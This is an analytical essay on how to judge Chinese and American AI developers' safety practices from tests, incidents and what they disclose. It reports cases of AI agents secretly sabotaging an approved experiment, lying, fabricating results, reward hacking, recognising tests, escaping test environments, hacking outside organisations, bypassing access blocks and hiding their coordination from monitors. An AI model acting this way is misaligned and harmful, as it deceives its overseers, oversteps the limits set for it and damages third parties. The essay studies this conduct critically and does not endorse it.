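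Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own Mythos model. It also found that fairly simple techniques could get around GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to Mythos because of the danger of misuse, so it has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. But the similar attack rates also suggest that Anthropic's lead is small, which is awkward for the company. NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems.

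Z.ai had delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for additional safety testing. The delay is evidence about its safety practice, and it suggests more care than Irregular's results do. Perhaps Z.ai tested for other dangers, or found these and either accepted them or didn't have time to fix them. An outsider who saw only Irregular's results might have guessed that Z.ai hadn't tested the model at all.

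The security company Mindgard reported another failure in September. Its researchers used a jailbreak to get Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to discuss biological weapons and assassinations and to offer further ideas, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. The researchers did not establish whether the information would have worked. Moonshot said it was reviewing the findings and welcomed third-party tests.

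Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits when such findings attract attention. It also reported only on Kimi, so its findings are a poor basis for comparing countries. Even for a single model, the result can depend on the choice of jailbreak. The Next Web reports that in tests by Neo Research, a three-year-old jailbreak failed on Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max but worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A tester who used only that jailbreak would have judged Kimi favorably.

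### Tests by Chinese institutions

Both American and Chinese organisations have found weaknesses in Chinese models. If only American organisations had found them, an official in Beijing could reasonably suspect bias.

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, runs a monitoring platform that covers 15 leading developers worldwide. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which covers the first edition from late 2025, reports that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on tests of safeguards. On a test of honesty, only four models scored above 80, and 30% of models scored below 50. Concordia had no patriotic reason to put two American companies first, so the agreement between its results and CAISI's makes both more credible.

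In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The August edition reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Risk can rise without developers becoming less careful, because models can become more capable while their safeguards stay the same or even improve. Concordia had also launched a new version of its platform in July, so changes in the tests may account for part of the jump.

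Shanghai AI Laboratory compared about 20 Chinese and Western models on seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, though some crossed yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. In July 2025 the laboratory placed every model below the yellow line for cyberattacks. The following February it published a new edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which also proposes ways to reduce the risks.

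The laboratory is state-backed and trains its own models, so it would gain little from alarming the public about Chinese AI. But it wants its framework to become a standard, which is more likely if other countries trust its results. It tested Chinese and Western models for the same risks against the same thresholds, which makes its results more useful for comparing countries than a test of one company's model.

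CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, tested only Chinese models. In July 2025, it evaluated 15 coding models and rated two as high risk. AI Safety in China reports that most of the 15 lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to ChinAI, CAICT also found that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced three times as much harmful content when testers used manipulative prompts.

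CAICT depends on companies volunteering their models, which may be why it reports most results without naming them. The ministry that oversees CAICT wants Chinese AI to succeed, so unflattering results from CAICT are more believable than flattering ones would be. Foreigners can easily miss these results. ChinAI's author had concluded that CAICT's safety testing had shrunk to little more than checking for hallucinations, but he withdrew that conclusion when he found the detailed tests of coding models.

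### Agents that deceive or disobey

Testers increasingly study what agents do when nobody has asked them to cause harm. In September 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models had deceived people, copied themselves or challenged restrictions (*China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, The Straits Times). In one study, agents powered by models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about what they could do in order to win a simulated business tender, and kept lying when told to try again. In another, agents that failed a task invented results and fabricated files.

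Most of these were controlled experiments, and researchers designed many of them to provoke failures. Some of the agents belonged to people outside China who used Chinese models. The number of studies also depends on how many researchers looked for deception, so 20 studies can't show whether Chinese agents deceive people more often than American ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit, told Reuters that American laboratories were seeing the same warning signs, and that the Chinese systems were less capable.

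*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that put agents from both countries in the same fictional scenario. Each agent worked at an AI company whose managers had approved an experiment that the agent had objected to. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and recorded whether the agent secretly sabotaged the experiment, openly interfered with it, refused or complied.

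Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. In one of them, it replaced a file so that the training appeared to work but had no effect, and it disclosed this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, by keeping an unauthorised backup. DeepSeek V4 and the other nine models never interfered secretly. Open interference was more common, occurring in 13 runs with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 10 with Kimi K2.6 and 8 with DeepSeek V4.

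Twenty runs aren't enough to rank most of these models. Lynch and colleagues' method for calculating 95% confidence intervals gives a range of about 1% to 24% for the true rate of a model that acted secretly once in 20 runs, and 0% to 16% for one that never did. So 20 runs can't show whether Kimi and DeepSeek differ. Gemini's interval, about 34% to 74%, is well above both of theirs.

Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Google. But they also reported open interference by Anthropic's models, and published all the transcripts. A bigger problem is that they repeatedly adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that other models may look better only because nobody found a version of the scenario that would make them misbehave.

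American models also did worst in a cybersecurity test that UK AISI described in August 2026. Xinhua's *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (2026) ("Some American AI models found to engage persistently in harmful behaviour in tests") reports that the institute ran seven models 122 times and found 19 actions clearly outside the test's limits. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards, and both companies replied that these conditions didn't reflect normal use.

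The headline from Xinhua, China's state news agency, is about American models. It doesn't name the other five, so its readers can't tell whether Chinese models behaved well or weren't in the test. A weaker model might also stay within the limits only because it doesn't know how to get past them. Someone who read only Lutnick's announcement and someone who read only Xinhua would reach opposite views about which country's models were dangerous, and both could cite real results.

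### Safeguards outside the weights

Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the refusals the developer trained into the model, but not any filters the developer runs around its own service.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, notes that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself rather than using the company's service. CAISI did the same with GLM-5.2. It tested the American models' safeguards and resistance to hijacking through their companies' services, with the filters on. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the Chinese companies' services might have given different results.

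This is a sensible way to measure the risk to users, because people who run GLM-5.2 themselves really don't have Z.ai's filters. But it can make equally careful companies look very different. Suppose two models each comply with half of all harmful requests, and both companies use a filter that blocks 90% of the harmful answers. A tester who uses one company's service would measure 5%. A tester who downloads the other company's weights would measure 50%. (These numbers are invented.)

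Having filters doesn't excuse a developer for releasing dangerous weights, since it knows the weights will be released without them. But the low score may reflect that decision rather than neglect throughout the company's work.

Trained refusals are also easy to remove from an open-weight model, as CAISI points out, so a high refusal rate in such a model offers limited protection against a determined attacker. It is better evidence about the developer, which made the effort to train the refusals. GLM-5.2's refusals of malicious cyber requests should therefore improve an outsider's opinion of Z.ai more than their opinion of the released model's safety.

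### Lack of skill, lack of money and neglect

Chinese models are also behind in general ability. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as an American model released six months earlier. If Chinese safety methods are behind by a similar amount, even a careful Chinese developer's models would do worse than the newest American ones. It would be fairer to compare each Chinese model with American models of similar ability as well as with the latest ones.

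Comparing one developer's results in different areas can help show whether it couldn't prevent a failure or neglected to. Z.ai evidently knew how to train GLM-5.2 to refuse malicious cyber requests and resist known hijacking attacks, which makes it less likely that the model answered so many sensitive biology questions because Z.ai couldn't train refusals. Z.ai may have concentrated on what would sell, since companies won't pay for an agent that obeys strangers and few customers will pay for a model that refuses biology questions.

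That is only mild evidence of a shortcut. A company needs biologists to decide which biology questions are dangerous, and Z.ai may have had few. A model that refuses too much also annoys legitimate scientists. Z.ai's results were better than those of the other Chinese models in the test, which one wouldn't expect from the most careless developer among them.

Some failures reveal little about a developer because nobody knows how to prevent them. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, a form of reward hacking that let it reach correct answers by breaking the rules. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* cites a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team which concludes that reward hacking is inevitable when developers keep optimising a model towards an imperfect goal. OpenAI has had the same problem with its agents,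 despite its greater resources.

Clement Neo, co-founder of Neo Research, thinks that Western laboratories such as Anthropic have invested heavily in research on alignment failures, while Chinese ones have concentrated on capability benchmarks. If he is right, Chinese developers would have weaker alignment methods because of how they spent their money. But a company that can barely afford enough chips to compete might make the same choice as one that doesn't care about safety. An outsider can't tell the two apart by testing the model and would have to know the company's budget.

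### Models that outsiders never see

Outsiders can test only the models that a company lets them use, usually after it has released them. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 unusually quickly, a week after the model came out as a service and four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights. But they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they called the results preliminary.

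Testing a released model doesn't show how carefully its developer contained earlier versions. A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, if it ever does, and a model that sabotages research or tries to escape could do so during that time. The developer may also add most of the refusal training near the end, so the released version can behave much better than the one its engineers worked with.

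This problem is worse for Chinese officials than for American ones. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can test them for as long as it likes. American companies mostly offer their models only through their own services. CAISI has been able to test Mythos and other American models with the companies' outer safeguards off, which a Chinese institute presumably can't do. Chinese officials must therefore rely heavily on what American companies and Western governments publish about the most capable American models.

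The difference in openness can also distort comparisons. Anyone can look for faults in GLM-5.3, so people will find and report more of them. A count of published failures would make the more open developer look more careless.

### Models that recognise tests

Neo Research studied evaluation awareness with a version of an Anthropic test that puts models in fictional situations where someone threatens their goals or continued operation. Its results, published in June 2026, can be set beside those of Lynch and colleagues, who recorded how often each model wrote that it might be in a test:

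| Model | Evaluation awareness, Neo Research | Wrote that it might be in a test, Lynch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | nearly 80% | 0–10% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% | 0–10% |
| GLM 5.1 | 39% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (V4 in the second test) | 17% | 0–10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 60% |

The American model scored highest in Neo's test. DeepSeek's low score isn't necessarily a good sign. According to The Next Web, the researchers attributed it to weaker reasoning, since V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it had recognised that the scenario was fictional but couldn't consistently act on this.

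Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 recognised Neo's scenarios as tests far more often than the one Lynch and colleagues used. The two groups may have measured awareness differently, and a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. But the gap suggests that evaluation awareness depends heavily on how realistic or familiar a test is, so Kimi's 60% rate shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

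It is also unclear whether Clement Neo's percentages show that the models changed their behaviour. The Next Web reports that Kimi recognised the test and adjusted its response in 60% of cases. *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, a notice for a talk by Neo, says only that Kimi showed evaluation awareness in 60% of test instances, and a model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

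The worst case is a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share t of the tests and misbehaves at a rate h when it doesn't recognise them, the tester will observe a rate of

(1 − t)h

Suppose testers see three models each misbehave in 4% of runs. If the models recognise tests as often as Neo found, the rate in real use would be about 5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 10% for Kimi K2.6 and 20% for Opus 4.5.

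Recognising a test might also make a model behave worse, if it treats the situation as fictional, with nothing at stake. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test, and in four of the eight where it didn't. Those numbers are too small to show an effect in either direction. Researchers can't reliably correct the scores until they know which way recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

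In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models' behaviour and security could differ in ways ordinary tests might miss. The report also recommends building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, so the committee had a policy to promote. The warning is still reasonable, but Neo's results give just as much reason to worry about American models.

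Such a warning can easily lead back to the inherent bad faith model, in which a failed test proves a Chinese developer careless and a pass means only that its model recognised the test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 in 100 models from careful developers pass a test, as do 80 in 100 from careless developers, partly because they recognise it. The likelihood ratio is then 90/80, or about 1.1, for a pass and 10/20, or 0.5, for a failure. A sceptic can fairly give a failure much more weight than a pass, but a pass still counts slightly in the developer's favour.

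## What do accidents, and silence about them, show?

An accident can expose weaknesses that a developer's own reports leave out. But accidents, like failed tests, make the more open side look worse, because outsiders mostly hear about accidents that a developer or victim chose to report. In August 2026, Felony Bench, a public tally of security incidents caused by AI models, listed seven for OpenAI, seven for Anthropic and one for Meta, according to StartupCafe's *Un model de inteligență artificială chinezesc a scăpat dintr-un mediu de testare*. Meta's lower count doesn't by itself show that it was more careful.

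If a developer has n accidents and a share d of them becomes public, a public tally of its accidents will be about nd. A developer that has 10 accidents and reports 70% of them will have a tally of seven, while one that has 20, of which 5% become public, will have a tally of one. Anyone who ranks developers by this tally is assuming that d is the same for all of them.

An outsider can learn more from how an accident came to light than from the accident itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in 100 careful developers have a serious accident in a given year and 60% of those report it themselves, while 80 in 100 careless developers have one and only 15% of those report it. An accident that the developer reported then has a likelihood ratio of 18/12, or 1.5, in favour of the developer being careful. If the developer kept quiet and a journalist found out, the ratio is 12/68, or about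 0.18, provided journalists are equally likely to catch both kinds of developer. If nobody ever finds the hidden accidents, a clean record is almost no evidence either way, with a ratio of 82/88, or about 0.93.

### Four American accidents

Four accidents of 2026 came to light in different ways:

| Accident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
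| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister, in September |
| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki | About two months, including part of June | Not disclosed | Reuters, by 7 September |

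While OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, the models got out of a closed test environment, broke into part of the company's own research systems, and then attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to leave one another messages and share discoveries.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes which safeguards were missing. The company had left off the protections that its customers' models have, which is normal in such a test and hardly a shortcut. It also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but didn't run them on these tests. That is harder to excuse, since monitoring a model doesn't lower its score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It may have left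 the monitors off to save computing power or because it trusted the test environment, and only the first would be a shortcut.

The agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about, which could happen to a careful developer. The missed warnings are stronger evidence of poor practice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI overlooked or failed to act on several. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the message system and getting forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know how far the agents' communication had gone, and OpenAI soon restarted the hacking tests.

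OpenAI publicly admitted its part only two days after its security alert, but Hugging Face had already announced an attack by an AI agent and was investigating it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so, and realised that its own models were the attackers. By then, OpenAI would have found it difficult to keep quiet. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" and didn't mention the signs from May, which it included in its account of 26 August.

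OpenAI also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. That period left out the first warnings and most of a later intrusion, in which the agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

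The wiki incident is better evidence of what OpenAI does when a victim can't identify it. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how agents made more than 15,000 edits to a nearly abandoned programming site, where they exchanged tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone, and confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. It conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, in a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

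Anthropic looked for accidents of its own after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment.

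Neither company had checked the connection properly or watched the runs as they happened, so the earliest break-in went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic therefore calls this an operational failure more than an alignment failure. That is fair for much of what happened, but Opus 4.7 identified its target as real in all four of its runs and kept attacking. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real, which is encouraging, though Anthropic rightly warns against seeing a trend in three incidents.

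Anthropic told its partner and the affected organisations within three days of identifying the incidents, and told the public three days later. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept the matter secret for some time. This makes its disclosure a better sign of openness than OpenAI's in July. But Anthropic also had less to lose, because OpenAI had already admitted to something worse, and Anthropic used its disclosure to list the ways its own accidents were milder.

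### The Medicare portal

The Australian accident happened after OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines, not during a hacking test. When the Medicare statistics portal blocked its requests, the agent got around the block and reached files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Isolating hacking tests more strictly would not have prevented the accident, since the agent had a legitimate reason to visit the site.

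Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the break-in to OpenAI's first message, but the company didn't know about the break-in for most of that period. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, citing documents the government tabled in parliament in November, reports that OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of runs and had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI then waited another 29 days before emailing the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts".

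OpenAI eventually wrote to a public inbox for reporting security flaws, and nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* quotes the message, which reported "a security vulnerability" in the portal and ended with "Best". OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Six days after the email, it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six cases. The Medicare case wasn't among them, because OpenAI puts cases that affect someone else on what it calls its "Slow Track".

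Australian officials weren't eager for publicity either. Information Age reports that the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. So even in a democracy, both the developer and the victim may prefer to delay an announcement, and an outsider who blames only the developer may be wrong.

No American law required OpenAI to tell the public about this. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover such events. An Illinois bill would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety failures, according to CPO Magazine. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst incidents within two days. But those reports go to officials.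 The European Commission confirmed receiving one about the wiki but wouldn't say when.

By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports. Some of these cases may have been trivial, but the figure suggests that the August tally of seven incidents covered a small part of the total.

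### The pauses

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it restart. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training. Anthropic's own post of 31 August describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

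These measures take time and money, but a company that has just attacked strangers' computers has lawyers, customers and legislators to satisfy, so even a careless developer might pause. What OpenAI did in September, after a much smaller failure, is therefore more informative.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and put 18 questions to an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI stopped the run, abandoned that model, and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Days later Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Nobody outside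 OpenAI was likely to notice the agent's questions, so the pause is fairly good evidence that the company had become more careful.

The same incident shows how a published rule can differ from practice. In August OpenAI announced that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and people were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI may not have put this alert in its most severe class, but an outsider who had read only the August rule would have expected a faster response.

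Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI told the public three weeks later. METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses during an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they hadn't verified the fixes.

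### What Chinese developers have admitted

Chinese developers have reported smaller failures, mostly in technical papers. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reviewed the papers from 2026 and found that Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all caught agents using network access in their test environments to look for answers elsewhere, including on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 had sometimes crashed its systems during early testing.

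DeepSeek admitted the most. Its model reached GitHub by other routes after the company denied it access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. MiniMax wrote about models that cheated on mathematical proofs but didn't discuss whether they had tried to leave their test environments. DeepSeek could report this much only because it had been watching its agents, yet a reader who counted admissions would rank it as more dangerous than MiniMax.

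In late September an Alibaba group compared the company's newest model, Qwen3.8, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the test environment to look for answers. That result might have suited Alibaba, which competes with Z.ai, but the group also reported that Qwen3.8 had made such attempts. The group didn't measure whether any of the attempts succeeded.

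None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or into another organisation's systems. The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that Kimi K3 attacked nobody after escaping the misconfigured British test environment, and that outsiders heard about the escape from an American firm. Moonshot had written about having difficulty controlling the agent, but not about the agent's habit of leaving test environments to look for answers.

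China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures of 2025 require organisations to report serious incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. If companies obey, officials in Beijing may learn about a serious Chinese accident sooner than officials in Washington learn about an American one. The EU's rule also sends reports to officials, so this secrecy isn't unique to China. But European and American journalists have a much better chance than Chinese journalists of publishing what officials don't disclose.

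Colville gives another example of how the state controls disclosure. Z.ai posted a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which the company claimed were already public. The list then disappeared, and the company now says on its website that future findings will appear in state vulnerability databases. The change supports his view that companies can disclose only what the government tolerates, although nobody has shown that officials ordered it. It is weaker evidence about hidden accidents, because a flaw in someone else's software isn't a failure of Z.ai's safety practice, and there are sound security reasons to publish such flaws carefully.

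### Why no comparable Chinese accident is public

The Reuters review of Chinese agents, published in The Straits Times, found no evidence that any had escaped to the wider internet on its own or evaded a shutdown. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had an accident like the one at Hugging Face, because such an accident might not be publicly reported.

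Chinese models may have been too weak to cause an accident. Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks American companies were debating. This could explain why no Chinese agent has done what OpenAI's did in July, which required exploiting a series of previously unknown flaws. It explains less well why Chinese models haven't had accidents like those at Anthropic, where the models used basic methods and the earliest case dates from April. In August, GLM-5.3 was four months behind the leading American systems, so it was roughly level with the American models of the spring.

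Chinese developers may also run fewer tests in which such an accident could happen. Few of them publish results on cyberattacks, and a company that never asks its models to hack can't have an accident while doing so. Anthropic had three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If a Chinese developer made the same mistakes at the same rate but did only a tenth as many runs, it would expect 0.3 incidents. Treating incidents as independent, its chance of having none would be

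exp(−0.3) ≈ 74%

So a developer no more careful than Anthropic could easily have a clean record with a smaller programme and ordinary luck. That can't be the whole explanation, because the accident in Australia began with a routine search for statistics, and Chinese companies also train agents for that kind of work.

Accidents may also have happened without anyone noticing. Anthropic discovered its own only because a competitor's admission prompted it to search, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident almost two months late. A company that hasn't gone back through its records could deny in good faith that it has had any accidents. No Chinese developer seems to have announced a search on the same scale.

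If an accident at one Chinese company hurt another, the Chinese public might never hear about it, because both companies would report to the same authorities, which could conceal it. Beijing could tell Washington through the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September, but the Trivium China Podcast doubted that Beijing would share such news.

An accident with a victim abroad would be harder to hide. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and a Chinese agent could well pick the same kind of target, since many Chinese companies publish their models on Hugging Face. But the victim has to notice the attack, which two of Anthropic's victims hadn't, and someone has to work out where it came from. OpenAI's agents were identifiable partly because OpenAI came forward.

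The lack of a publicly reported accident in China is too weak as evidence for Xinhua's readers to conclude that Chinese laboratories contain their models better, or for an American to conclude that Beijing must be covering something up. Fewer tests and poor record-keeping could explain the silence without a conspiracy, so they are a better first guess than concealment until there is a sign that something happened.

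### The anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk

Scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme often believed that the Americans were cheating too. The programme had an accident that outsiders argued about for more than a decade. In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, began to fall ill with anthrax, a livestock disease that people can catch by touching infected animals, eating their meat or breathing in spores. At least 66 people died. The city contained Compound 19, a secret military microbiology site.

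Local newspapers warned residents not to eat uninspected meat. Rumours of an accident at the military site reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the US government asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet Union replied that people had eaten tainted meat. This was plausible because anthrax was common among animals in the region, and sheep and cows south of the city had died of it in April 1979.

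American intelligence analysts already suspected Compound 19, and they concluded that spores had escaped from it and that people had inhaled them. Satellite pictures from the time appeared to show roadblocks and decontamination vehicles around the site, and the Soviet defence minister had reportedly visited the city. The analysts were right about the cause, although early Western reports of up to 1,000 deaths were far too high.

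Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had studied the evidence for the CIA in 1980, thought that the Soviet account might be true. He discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986. In 1988 some of them came to the United States and presented their case, with autopsy photographs, to American scientists, many of whom found it plausible. These scientists had reason to be cautious about American accusations. The US government was right about Sverdlovsk, but in the same decade it wrongly accused the Soviet Union of supplying a poison called "yellow rain" for use in South-East Asia. Meselson helped to show that the yellow spots were probably bee droppings.

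In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's leader in the region in 1979, said that the military had caused the outbreak. It took physical evidence to settle the matter, because Yeltsin, as president of the new Russia, had political reasons to blame the old regime. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes. With colleagues, they reported in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979* (1993) that the damage in the victims' chests fitted inhaled spores.

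Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin interviewed the families of the dead, and the team mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues published the results in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Animals had died in villages along the same line, up to about 50 kilometres away, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people fell ill. Tainted meat might have caused a cluster of cases, but not one that followed the wind on a single day.

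Even this didn't reveal what had gone wrong inside. Ken Alibek wrote that workers removed a clogged filter, a supervisor failed to record the removal in the log, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. He had heard this from others and gave a different date for the accident. If he was right, an omission as ordinary as the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular killed dozens of people, and outsiders learned about the omission only because he had emigrated.

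Soviet silence was weak evidence of an accident, because the government also kept quiet about plane crashes and natural disasters. If, for example, it would have hidden 95 in 100 military accidents and 80 in 100 natural outbreaks, silence would have been only about 1.2 times as likely after an accident as after a natural outbreak. The length of the outbreak was misleading at first. People kept falling ill for about six weeks, which seemed to fit contaminated meat stored in freezers better than a single cloud of spores. That changed when researchers paid more attention to old experiments in which inhaled spores had stayed in monkeys' lungs for weeks before causing disease.

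People's actions at the time were more informative. Soldiers decontaminated a laboratory, and fire crews washed trees and the outsides of buildings in the city, which would be strange responses to food poisoning from bad meat. The best clue was the victims' addresses. These existed from the first week, but the Soviet Union never offered them to foreign scientists, who could have used them to check the story about meat.

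With AI, the closest thing to those addresses is the logs of the computers an agent has visited. The Nightingale collective, the outsiders who studied the German wiki, used such traces. They noticed that the agents' edits stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. They inferred, before OpenAI had admitted anything, that people at the company had found out and shut the agents down.

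## What evidence could overturn the presumption?

The people who studied the German wiki could interpret the agents' sudden silence because they had some idea of what would cause it. A government that presumes its rival is careless likewise needs some idea of what a careful developer would do that a careless one wouldn't. It should decide this before the evidence arrives, because afterwards almost anything can seem to fit the presumption.

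Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival developer is careful, or odds of 3 to 7. The table shows how each of three findings, on its own, would change that belief. The numbers illustrate the method and aren't estimates of how developers behave.

| What the official learns | Likely if careful | Likely if careless | Likelihood ratio | New belief that the developer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
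| It published a safety framework | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 36% |
| It said nothing about its tests | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 19% |
| It delayed a release after the model failed a safety test | 30% | 3% | 10 | 81% |

After a delay, the odds that the developer is careful become 3/7 × 10 = 30/7, which is a probability of 30/37, or about 81%. A published framework changes the official's belief very little, because most careless developers in this example publish one too. If the official hears of no delay, the belief falls only to 24%, since most careful developers don't delay releases either.

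If all three things were true of one developer, multiplying the ratios would give 76%. That calculation is a little too simple because it treats the three as unrelated, but a developer that admits to a failed test has already disclosed something about its tests.

Changes of this size could affect policy. In the earlier example, skipping an outside review made sense only if a state was at least 72% sure that its rival was careless. This official starts at 70%. Silence about tests would raise that to 81%, and a delayed release would lower it to 19%.

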